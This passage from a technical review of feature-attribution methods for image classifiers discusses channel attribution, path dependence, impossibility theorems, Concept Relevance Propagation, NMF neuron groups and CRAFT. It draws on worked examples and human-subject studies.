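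These results support Olah and colleagues' decision to move attribution away from pixels, but they also suggest that the maps for GoogLeNet's earlier layers are less trustworthy than those near the logits. Mixed4d lies between the layers tested. The displays show several layers side by side in the same style, with no warning that their accuracy may differ.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge a limit of the collage test. When two photographs show different breeds of dog, a feature in one can raise the network's score for the other breed. A map that marks both photographs will then do worse on the test, even though it describes the network correctly.

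Rao and colleagues also found that blurring can improve localization considerably. On VGG11, smoothing the activation-times-gradient maps helped at both the input and the middle layer, and larger blurs helped more. Smoothing brought no such improvement on ResNet-18. They suspected batch normalization, a step that recentres activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of contributions. Smoothing also failed to help consistently on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization. GoogLeNet's original design predates batch normalization, so the blurring in the 2018 interfaces might improve localization as well as the maps' appearance. However, the test favours smooth maps because the correct answer is always one large square.

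Herdt and colleagues found further support for using hidden layers. In each of four networks, they looked for the layer with the best insertion score and the layer with the best deletion score. In six of these eight comparisons, the best layer was a hidden layer rather than the input. They also applied the randomization test to DeepLift maps from an early layer of ResNet-34. The scores became much worse as they randomized more layers, which suggests that the maps depend on what the network learned. But in the deletion test, maps from a completely random network still scored slightly better than pure noise, so some of what a map shows comes from the network's architecture.

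Researchers still use activation times gradient on newer models. *CREG* (Tan, 2026) computes it at several layers of vision-language models, which process images together with text, to study how they answer questions about where objects are. Tan's criticism of Grad-CAM resembles the one in the 2018 article. A heatmap can show that the model used a cup and a plate without showing whether it treated the cup as left of the plate or above it. CREG therefore converts the attributions into directions around a reference object.

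### What people learn from heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap may not help the person looking at it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 people. Participants used the explanations to judge whether a prediction was correct, or to pick the correct prediction from several. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions for people to tell them apart reliably.

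This finding matters for catching errors. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, a map for "wolf" will probably highlight the animal's head, just as a map for a correct answer would. A viewer who sees the relevant part of the image highlighted may become more confident in the wrong answer.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's behaviour. Its 1,150 participants studied a classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its answers for new images. Heatmaps helped people notice that a classifier relied on a misleading cue and learn an unfamiliar strategy for telling leaves apart. They did not help people anticipate a classifier's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. A heatmap's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the problem. It helps most when the location of the evidence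 is informative, as when a classifier relies on the background instead of the animal.

Both studies tested maps laid over the input image. The display in the 2018 article shows more at each position, including a picture of what the hidden layer detected and a list of the classes it supported. That could help with the husky if the picture showed that the network had detected snow or a wolf's muzzle. The display could also be more persuasive without being more accurate. No published experiment seems to have compared the full display with an ordinary heatmap, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

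## Channel attribution, from detectors to classes

Spatial attribution gives each position in a photograph a score for each class, but that score combines all the detectors active there. Channel attribution sums the same quantities in the other direction. It takes activation times gradient for one channel and adds it up over all positions:

A_c[z] = Σ_{x,y} a[x, y, z] · ∂L_c / ∂a[x, y, z]

For mixed4d, this gives 528 scores for each class. Each score estimates how much one detector raised or lowered the class's logit across the whole photograph.

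### From neurons to a score for each channel

In the invented example with one position on the puppy and one on the kitten, the floppy-ear channel contributed 5 × 0.6 to "Labrador retriever" on the puppy and 1 × 0.2 on the kitten. Its score is the sum, 3.2. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Channel | "Labrador retriever" | "tiger cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3.2 | −1.2 | 4.4 |
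| Striped fur | −1.8 | 3.0 | −4.8 |
| Eye | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

Adding the scores of the two positions gives the same totals. The position scores show that each animal supported its own class, and the channel scores show that ears and stripes, but not eyes, made the difference.

Adding over positions can also hide opposing effects. If an eye detector raised the Labrador logit by 2 on the puppy and lowered it by 2 on the kitten, its score would be 0, the same as for a channel that never responded. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both ways of adding up "extremely lossy" and says they can leave out important information.

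But summing over positions removes one source of noise. Max pooling can switch credit between two positions with nearly equal activations, but both belong to the same channel, so the channel's total hardly changes. Olah and colleagues describe their corrections for max pooling as an extra step for spatial attribution only.

### Comparing "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat"

The article's opening figure uses channel attribution to compare two possible labels for the photograph of the puppy and kitten, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". It shows mixed4d channels that matter for each label side by side. Each channel appears as its feature visualization with a "net evidence" score, and hovering over it shows a heatmap of where the channel was active. A natural measure of net evidence is the difference between a channel's scores for the two labels, as in the last column of the table.

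Attribution estimates effects on logits, and a class's probability depends on all 1,000 of them, so scores for only two classes are easy to overinterpret. Olah and Satyanarayan write in their blog post that detecting a floppy ear increases the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Suppose the ear detector adds 3.2 to the Labrador logit and 4.0 to the beagle logit. The probability of "Labrador retriever" then rises relative to "tiger cat" but falls by more than half relative to "beagle", because e^(−0.8) is about 0.45.

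A second diagram covers several layers and lets the user follow a channel through the network. Hovering over a channel shows its activations as a heatmap on the photograph and lists the classes it supports most. Clicking on it shows which channels in lower layers contributed most to it and which channels in higher layers it supported most. As with positions, scoring one channel's contribution to another requires a number to replace the class logit, such as the sum of the higher-layer channel's activations over all positions.

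Tracing the floppy-ear channel in mixed4d back to a fur texture in mixed3a doesn't show that the texture raised the Labrador logit. The same texture could also feed cat detectors, so its total effect on the logit might be zero or negative. The heatmap shows that the floppy-ear channel was active on the puppy's head, but not how much the activity there affected the logit, because the gradient can differ from one position to another.

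The list of classes can help users notice polysemantic neurons. If a channel's picture shows a dog but the channel strongly supports "sports car", the picture may show only part of what the channel detects. Users could not see this mismatch from a semantic dictionary alone.

### TCAV and concepts chosen by people

Olah and colleagues compared channel attribution with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that Kim and colleagues were developing at about the same time. TCAV also measures how a class score depends on activity inside the network, but it starts with a concept that a person has chosen.

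To study stripes, for example, a researcher collects some images with stripes and some without. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the activations of one layer, which gives a direction v that points towards "more stripes". The sensitivity of class c to the concept is then

S_c = v · ∂L_c / ∂a

which is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in that direction. The TCAV score for a class is the fraction of its photographs for which this rate is positive.

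Channel attribution multiplies the gradient by the activation, and TCAV does not. In the invented example, the striped-fur channel has a gradient of 0.5 for "tiger cat" on both the kitten and the puppy. If v points along that channel, TCAV's sensitivity is also 0.5 on both, because more stripes would favour "tiger cat" on either animal. The channel's attribution is 3.0 on the kitten but 0 on the puppy, which has no stripes. TCAV therefore estimates how adding a concept would change the class score, while channel attribution estimates how much the detected pattern contributed to the score in this photograph.

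TCAV's results come with names, so a researcher can state a hypothesis about "stripes" before running the test. But it can't find a concept that nobody thought to collect images for. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) adds that labelled examples risk confirmation bias, and that the sensitivities for single photographs are usually unstable because very deep networks have noisy gradients. Channel attribution needs no labelled concepts, but the user has to work out what each channel means.

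### Path dependence

Giving each channel a score suggests that each one contributed a separate amount, which is misleading when a network responds to a combination of channels. For example, if f = a · b, with a = 2 and b = 3, then f is 6. The gradient is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so activation times gradient credits 6 to each input, or 12 in total, which is twice the value of f.

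One could instead start with both inputs at zero and raise them one at a time, crediting each input with the change it produces. Raising a leaves f at 0 because b is still 0. Raising b then takes f from 0 to 6, so b gets all the credit. In the reverse order, a gets all of it. The attribution is path-dependent, meaning it depends on the route between the two states.

Thresholds can cause the same problem in GoogLeNet's layers above mixed4d, even though those layers don't multiply activations together. The table adds two functions that such layers can compute. The function max(0, a + b − 4) needs both inputs, as a dog detector might need both an ear and a snout. The function min(2, a + b) needs only one of them, as when either of two floppy-ear detectors is enough. Each cell gives the credit for a and then for b, again at a = 2 and b = 3.

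| Method | a · b = 6 | max(0, a + b − 4) = 1 | min(2, a + b) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6, 6 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Raise a first, then b | 0, 6 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Raise b first, then a | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Raise both together (integrated gradients) | 3, 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| Drop in output from removing one input | 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A total of 12 for the product isn't necessarily a mistake, because the last row shows that removing either input lowers f by 6. For the threshold, however, activation times gradient gives 2 and 3, although removing either input would lower the output by only 1. In the last column, two detectors that together account for the whole output each get a score of 0, and removing them one at a time wouldn't reveal their importance either.

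### The reply from 2018 and its evidence

Olah and colleagues raised path dependence but did not think it dominated the attributions. They argued that the mapping between adjacent layers is nearly linear and that, in their experience, attribution is more consistent from high-level features than from pixels.

The first argument is largely right. The function max(0, a + b − 4) is a single neuron with two weights of 1 and an offset of −4. Before the threshold, the neuron's input is 2 + 3 − 4, and the contributions of 2 and 3 don't depend on the order in which one adds them. Path dependence appears only when one tries to divide up the neuron's output. But each block that the article calls a layer has more than one step. GoogLeNet puts a small filter with its own threshold in front of the two larger filters, so even attribution from mixed4d to mixed4e can cross an extra threshold.

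The article mentioned "technicalities about correlated inputs" but did not pursue them, though they could matter for a network with several similar floppy-ear detectors. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of others. The proof relies on there being different models that perform about equally well, so it is mainly a reason not to generalize from one trained model to another. A user can still ask which ear detector this GoogLeNet relied on, but a retrained copy may not rely on its ear detectors in the same proportions.

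The second argument is plausible because there are fewer thresholds to cross. At most seven layers with weights lie between mixed4d and the logits, compared with 22 between the pixels and the logits. But the article's only evidence was the group's experience. It reported no measurement of how much the scores changed from one path to another. It suggested that interfaces could show users the path dependence, but it presented no such display.

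Independent evidence shows that the path matters for pixels. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies it by each input value's change from the baseline. Kapishnikov (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced some of the noise in the resulting maps to the choice of path. For a photograph of a house finch, an adaptive path put less noise outside the bird than the straight line did, with the same black baseline. This supports the claim that attribution to pixels is fragile, but it doesn't show that attribution to channels is sound. The collage tests by Rao and colleagues fit the same pattern, since activation times gradient did poorly at the input and very well in the last layer. However, those tests scored attribution to positions rather than channels, and they did not vary the path.

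Integrated gradients could also test the claim in hidden layers. This would mean raising all of mixed4d's activations from zero to their actual values, averaging the gradients along the way and comparing the resulting channel ranking with the article's. Agreement would suggest that the linear formula introduces little error on that photograph. The baseline is still a choice, though zero is less arbitrary for channels than black is for pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines the assumptions behind several image baselines.

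Ablation, or switching off part of a network, is a more direct check. Ablating the channels of mixed4d one at a time takes 528 partial runs and gives the effects on all 1,000 classes, whereas gradients need a backward pass for each class. Ablation is therefore practical for a full table, but gradients take much less compute when the user cares about only two classes. The article did not report an ablation check.

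Researchers who study language models face the same trade-off. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and reruns the model. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses gradients to approximate the result much faster. When the replacement value is zero, the estimated drop is activation times gradient, so the 2018 formula can be seen as a quick estimate of an ablation. Researchers can use the estimate to choose which channels to test, then run the network to check whether it was right.

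### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the table, the scores from integrated gradients always add up to the output, but this doesn't make the method a safe replacement for the linear formula. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that this property, called completeness, can make an attribution less useful. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

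A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

The theorem concerns a person who uses attributions to decide between two ways the model might behave near an example. For instance, the output might rise or fall as one input increases. If specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true, then

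specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any rule the person could apply to the attributions. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and does equally well.

For example, consider two functions of a single input. Let f₁(x) = x, and let f₂ rise as 3x until x = 0.5 and then fall as 2 − x. Both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the example x = 1, so any complete method gives both an attribution of 1. But near the example, increasing x raises f₁ and lowers f₂. The attribution doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the difference between the function's values at the baseline and the example.

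The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary within a neighbourhood of the example, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood. Second, the set of possible models must include functions that behave in any specified way near the example and have different linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of GoogLeNet's type satisfy the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

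The theorem doesn't apply directly to the article's channel scores, because activation times gradient is generally not complete. It gives 1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂, which correctly shows the direction of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always be used to determine whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. But the score of −1 doesn't mean that removing the input would raise the output, since setting x to zero lowers f₂ from 1 to 0. Olah and colleagues expected that a designer could substitute almost any attribution method in their interfaces, but the substitution would change what the number attached to the same picture of a floppy ear measures.

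Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could reveal which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

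This result is a serious problem for pixel heatmaps. It is weaker evidence about channel attribution, because the image experiments used individual pixels as features, and Olah and colleagues had already rejected pixels as units of explanation. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the channels of a hidden layer. Doing so could fairly test the 2018 reply by showing whether the attributions of mixed4d's channels predict what happens when those channels change.

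Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. In their example, detecting a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs, even with a known limit on how fast the output can change. By comparison, removing one specified channel from one photograph takes a single run.

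### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat and colleagues proposed Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), a close successor to channel attribution. CRP shows which channels contributed to a prediction, where in the image each contribution came from, and what each channel responds to when the network uses it. Achtibat and colleagues credit the 2018 article with an "informal proof-of-concept" of this kind of explanation.

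The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score of a class and passes it down through the network. A neuron j with relevance R_j divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

R_{i←j} = (z_{ij} / z_j) · R_j, where z_{ij} = a_i · w_{ij} and z_j = Σ_i z_{ij}

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. Each input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

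CRP adds a filter to this process. When relevance reaches a chosen layer, CRP sets it to zero for every channel except one, such as a fur detector, and then continues down to the pixels. The heatmap shows only the part of the evidence for "dog" that passed through the fur detector. Adding up its values gives that channel's contribution to the prediction.

Achtibat and colleagues criticize the 2018 article for relying on a linear approximation, but the basic LRP rule is very close to that approximation. In a network with no offsets, suppose R_j equals a_j times the gradient g_j. An active neuron has a_j = z_j, so input i receives a_i · Σ_j w_{ij} · g_j, which is its activation times its gradient. In practice, LRP combines several modified rules, so its results differ from those of the linear formula. Still, making the scores add up doesn't remove the ambiguity of path dependence.

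The filter improves on the 2018 heatmaps, which showed where a channel was active. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all responded to buttons or keys in VGG-16, an older image classifier. On a photograph of a remote control, the channels' activation maps were partly similar. CRP showed that two channels for round buttons supported "remote control", a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth had no relevance. For a laptop, the signs of the relevance scores were almost reversed.

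Achtibat and colleagues used photographs instead of synthesized pictures to show what a channel detects. They chose the photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, a method they call Relevance Maximization, and cropped or masked them to the relevant part. One VGG-16 channel seemed to respond to white strokes, based on the photographs that activated it most. The photographs in which it was most relevant showed that the network mainly used it to detect written characters.

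This channel turned out to be part of a fault, the network's use of watermarks to classify photographs. On a photograph of a safe, the channel responded to a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark's region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. They concluded that the watermark had helped the network but had not been decisive, since the network could also recognize the safe from other features. They also searched for other classes that used the channel and found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network also used the channel to detect a puma's whiskers and spider webs, so deleting it could damage correct predictions.

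CRP can also trace a channel down through the layers, as the 2018 diagram did. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel that seemed to detect an animal on a branch drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The relevance comes from the predicted class, so the graph shows what contributed to the channel during that prediction, which reduces the risk of following a connection unrelated to the label.

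Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP with people recruited online. They trained two classifiers, only one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation. The table shows how often the two best groups and the worst group were right.

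| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was significantly more accurate than every other method, including SHAP and LRP, but its users still blamed the border in about 27% of the cases where it had no effect. They also rated its explanations the least clear. People who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but performed little better than chance.

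This is some of the best evidence that showing people what a channel detects, as well as where it matters, can help them. Only the CRP group saw reference photographs and separate heatmaps for each channel, so it is unclear which part of the explanation helped. Participants also knew which artifact to look for, so the study measured whether they could confirm a suspected fault. Finding an unknown one would probably be harder. No group used the 2018 display, with its synthesized pictures and linear attributions.

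## Neuron groups found by matrix factorization

Position scores don't show which detectors supported a label, and channel scores don't show where in the photograph the evidence was. Showing both would require displaying all 103,488 neurons of mixed4d. Even the 528 channels are a lot to look at, and Olah and colleagues thought a person would need hours to understand the many channels that each affect the output slightly.

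In any one photograph, many neurons respond together. On the puppy's face, channels for ears, snouts and fur all respond at the same few positions, and many other channels hardly respond anywhere. Olah and colleagues therefore grouped the neurons so that each group combines a pattern of positions with a pattern of channels.

### Factorizing one photograph's activations

The method first flattens the cube of activations into a matrix A, with a row for each of the 196 positions and a column for each of the 528 channels. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then approximates this matrix as a sum of K groups:

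A[p, z] ≈ Σₖ S[p, k] · C[k, z]

Here S[p, k] is the strength of group k at position p, and C[k, z] is the share of channel z in that group. The 196 strengths of a group, put back into a 14-by-14 square, form a map of where it is active. Its 528 channel shares form a direction, so feature visualization can make a picture of it. The program looks for the S and C, with no negative entries, that minimize the squared error

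‖A − SC‖² = Σ_{p,z} (A[p, z] − Σₖ S[p, k] · C[k, z])²

Six groups need 6 × 196 = 1,176 numbers for the maps and 6 × 528 = 3,168 for the channels. The total of 4,344 is about 4% of the number of entries in the original matrix, and the user sees only six maps and six pictures.

The older ways of dividing the cube are special cases of this formula. The approximation is exact with 196 groups that each cover one position, or with 528 groups that each contain one channel. NMF uses far fewer groups, fitted to keep the approximation error as small as possible.

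Flattening also discards information about which positions are neighbours. Shuffling the rows of A would leave the best groups unchanged and shuffle their maps in the same way. So if a group's map forms a compact patch over the puppy's face, the compactness comes from the activations, not from an assumption in the method.

For a given number of components, principal component analysis (PCA) compresses a matrix with the smallest squared error, as *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) explains. But PCA allows negative weights, so a component might mean "ears minus stripes", and a viewer would have to subtract one picture from another. NMF groups can only be added together, which suits GoogLeNet because its activations are never negative. Olah and colleagues accepted NMF's larger error because its groups seemed to them more independent and more meaningful,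 though they reported this as their experience and did not measure it.

### Six groups for the puppy and the kitten

Olah and colleagues released code that applies this method to mixed4d for the photograph of the puppy and kitten, with K = 6. The code gives each group a colour and a synthesized picture, and shows the six coloured maps beside the photograph. Moving the cursor over a group's picture highlights where in the photograph the group is active.

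The code also estimates how much each group contributed to a class, again using activation times gradient:

G_c[k] = Σ_{p,z} S[p, k] · C[k, z] · ∂L_c / ∂A[p, z]

The table gives the output for the two classes. The differences use the values before rounding.

| Group | "Labrador retriever" | "tiger cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
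| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |
| Total | 4.37 | −0.17 | 4.54 |

Groups 1 and 2 provide nearly all the support for "Labrador retriever". Groups 5 and 6 favour "tiger cat", but group 6 does so mainly by lowering the Labrador logit. Group 4 raises both logits by almost the same amount, so it doesn't help separate them. Group 3 lowers both, though it may support one of the other 998 classes. The code numbers the groups from left to right by where each map peaks, so one would expect this pattern if the puppy is on the left of the photograph.

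The user has to look at the map and the picture to tell what a group detected, because the numbers don't show it. The picture has the same weaknesses as any other feature visualization.

The totals are also not the logits. Above mixed4d, GoogLeNet consists of weighted sums, offsets, thresholds and pooling, so for a given photograph each logit splits exactly into three parts:

L_c = Σₖ G_c[k] + Σ_{p,z} R[p, z] · ∂L_c / ∂A[p, z] + B_c

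R = A − SC is what the six groups don't reproduce, and B_c is the contribution of the offsets in later layers. The code reports only the groups' contributions, so a total of −0.17 for "tiger cat" doesn't mean that the network's logit for that class was close to zero. Removing group 1 also wouldn't necessarily lower the Labrador logit by 3.75, because the gradients would change as later neurons crossed their thresholds.

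Another problem is that the same activations can have more than one factorization. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), whose method *CRAFT* builds on NMF, note that the solution is generally not unique and that the usual algorithm finds only a local optimum. The earlier invented example shows how this can affect the scores. Its activations for floppy ear, striped fur and eye were (5, 0, 4) on the puppy and (1, 6, 4) on the kitten. Both solutions in the table reproduce these activations exactly with two groups.

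| | Channel pattern | Strength on puppy | Strength on kitten | "Labrador retriever" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, group 1 | (5, 0, 4) | 1 | 0 | 3.40 |
| Solution A, group 2 | (1, 6, 4) | 0 | 1 | −1.20 |
| Solution B, group 1 | (5, 0, 4) | 1 | 0.2 | 3.68 |
| Solution B, group 2 | (0, 6, 3.2) | 0 | 1 | −1.48 |

In solution A, the second group includes a little of the floppy-ear channel. In solution B, the first group, which includes that channel, is weakly present on the kitten. The total is 2.20 in both cases, but the groups get different scores, and a viewer would describe them differently. Both solutions have the same squared error, so it can't be used to choose between them.

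### Choosing what to factorize

The six groups above come from factorizing activations, so they summarize what the network detected. A large area of grass that strongly activates several channels could take up one of the six groups even if it had no effect on the label. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a designer could instead factorize the gradients, to emphasize what could change the output, or the attributions, to emphasize what caused the present output. A designer could also balance the three aims.

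Gradients and attributions contain negative numbers, which NMF can't handle. One workaround would be to give each channel two columns, one for its positive values and one for the absolute values of its negative ones. Olah and colleagues mentioned that one can adapt standard software by manipulating the matrix, but the groups they displayed came from activations.

The Building Blocks of Interpretability also includes a flow diagram, built by Ian Johnson, for following groups from layer to layer. If the program factorizes each layer separately, a group in a lower layer may feed several groups in the layer above, which makes the diagram hard to read. To make the layers compatible, the program first finds N groups in the upper layer. It then replaces every channel of the lower layer with N copies and divides each activation among the copies in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution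 to each upper group.

In an invented example, an eye channel in the lower layer has an activation of 4 on both animals, and the upper layer has one group for the puppy and one for the kitten. On the puppy, the eye's attributions to these groups are 0.9 and −0.1, so the program splits the 4 into 3.6 and 0.4. On the kitten, they are 0.2 and 0.6, so it splits the 4 into 1 and 3. NMF can now put the puppy's eyes and the kitten's eyes into different groups, although the same channel detected both. Adding the copies back together gives a factorization of the original matrix.

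The method uses absolute values, so it treats evidence for and against an upper group alike. A channel that strongly suppressed the kitten group could therefore end up in the lower group that the diagram links to the kitten. Olah and colleagues weren't confident that their definition of compatibility was the best and expected later work to replace it.

The Building Blocks of Interpretability also acknowledges a more basic limit, that the groups describe a single photograph. The program computes new groups for every image, and group 2 in one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so a user can't check whether a group keeps its meaning or learn from one photograph what to expect of another. The user also has to choose the number of groups. The released code uses six for the puppy and kitten and five for a photograph of flowers. Unrelated things share a group if there are too few, and one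 thing may split into several groups if there are too many.

### CRAFT, which finds groups for a whole class

*CRAFT* removes the first of these limits by factorizing many images at once. It collects the images to which the network gives a certain label, including those it labels wrongly, and cuts them into crops. Each crop goes through the network and gives one row of the matrix, averaged over positions if the network is convolutional. NMF then produces a set of channel patterns, or "concepts", for the class. For a new image, the program keeps these patterns fixed and calculates only their strengths, so the same concept can appear in many images. (Other researchers have used NMF across many inputs to study a game-playing agent.)

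A concept found near the output sometimes mixes several things. CRAFT then takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer. This found more specific parts of the "parachute" class. To test whether this made the concepts clearer, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would give 20%. People with experience in machine learning got 70% right for the original concepts and 75% for the more specific ones, which was not a significant difference. People without that experience improved significantly, from 61% to 67% (p = .043).

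CRAFT also has a different way of measuring importance. It multiplies the strength of every concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, runs the altered activations through the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. The score of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all other random numbers) ] / Var(Y)

where Y is the output. This is the share of the variation that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. It can give credit to two detectors when either would be enough for the label, a case in which activation times gradient may give both a score of 0. Fel and colleagues removed and restored concepts in order of importance, and the output changed faster when they used Sobol indices than when they used the sensitivities from TCAV.

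In one of the paper's examples, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow. An ordinary heatmap of the same photograph did not suggest this explanation.

For a more systematic test, they repeated the 2022 experiment on whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers to new images. Utility is participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation, so 1 means no benefit. ACE is an older method that finds concepts by clustering pieces of images. The last row gives results for the 2018 attribution formula applied to pixels.

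| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Pixel value times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Participants had to work out how the husky and wolf classifier was biased. Those who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted the classifier's answers correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw none. This is strong evidence that groups of neurons can help people find a fault. On leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was only 0.02. On foxes, where the task was to understand the classifier's mistakes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanations, and no other method clearly helped.

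These results don't carry over directly to the 2018 display, because CRAFT's groups come from many images and people could see several crops for each concept. But CRAFT did better on the first two tasks with its heatmaps than without them, which suggests that it helps to show both what the network detected and where.

### Whether the groups preserve the prediction

NMF minimizes the error in reconstructing the activations, but a small error in an important direction can change the network's output considerably. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested this on images that ResNet-34 had originally classified correctly. They rebuilt the activations from the concepts and passed them to the rest of the network. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy for the class "train" fell to 40%. In other classes, the predicted label stayed the same but the probabilities changed substantially.

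Their own method adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

U contains the strengths of the concepts and W their channel patterns. The function h is the last part of the network, and KL measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. With this penalty, the network kept the correct label for every image in the same test, though the activations were sometimes slightly less accurate, as expected. Removing the most important concepts also lowered accuracy faster than it did with CRAFT, with scores of 0.89 and 0.75 respectively on ImageNet.

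The concepts can change too. For a set of rabbit photographs, CRAFT ranked the head highest, whereas Bhusal and colleagues found that fur on the body mattered most. They regard fur as closer to what the network used, but their evidence doesn't settle the question, because the penalty makes the rebuilt activations lead to the same prediction, and different sets of concepts could do this equally well. They also did not test whether people understand the new concepts.

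*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* doesn't check whether the six neuron groups capture what GoogLeNet uses to label the photograph. This would be easy to test by replacing mixed4d's activations with the sum of the six groups and seeing whether GoogLeNet still gives the photograph the same label. If the label changes, the groups leave out something that the decision depends on.

### Neurons and dictionary elements compared in tests with people

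Neuron groups and CRAFT are both based on the assumption that a combination of channels is easier to understand than a single one, partly because many neurons are polysemantic. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption in three online experiments with ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The study recruited 481 people and reported 16,835 responses, but its analysis covers only the 392 people who passed the attention checks and met the other requirements. The number of responses is exactly 35 for each person recruited, so it seems to include responses from the people who were excluded.

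They chose 80 neurons in each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet-50 and 11 layers of VGG-16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT to factorize the activations of its whole layer into ten elements. They matched the neuron with the element that was most often the strongest in those photographs. This "dictionary element" was a direction that combined many neurons of the same layer.

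The task was similar to the one Borowski and colleagues used with GoogLeNet, and used nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs as references. Each participant judged either neurons or dictionary elements, but not both. The experiments used only photographs, so they didn't test synthesized images.

In the first experiment, the strongly and weakly activating photographs showed different categories of things, so participants could sometimes answer by elimination, a shortcut that *Capability ≠ Interpretability* later measured. For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. If they couldn't find enough, they used broader categories, such as dogs in general instead of a single breed. This worked for all but one neuron, which they dropped from the comparison.

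| Experiment | Network | Matched categories | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG-16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with dictionary elements than with neurons in all three experiments. Matching the categories widened the gap for ResNet-50 from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the advantage did not come from category clues. Dictionary elements from later layers were easier to recognize (the correlation with depth was 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG-16), but neurons showed no significant trend with depth.

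An element might be easy to recognize and still have no influence on the network's decisions. Colin and colleagues checked for this by multiplying each activation by its gradient. Dictionary elements were about as important as their matching neurons in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG-16. The check used the same linear approximation as the 2018 article and did not intervene on the network.

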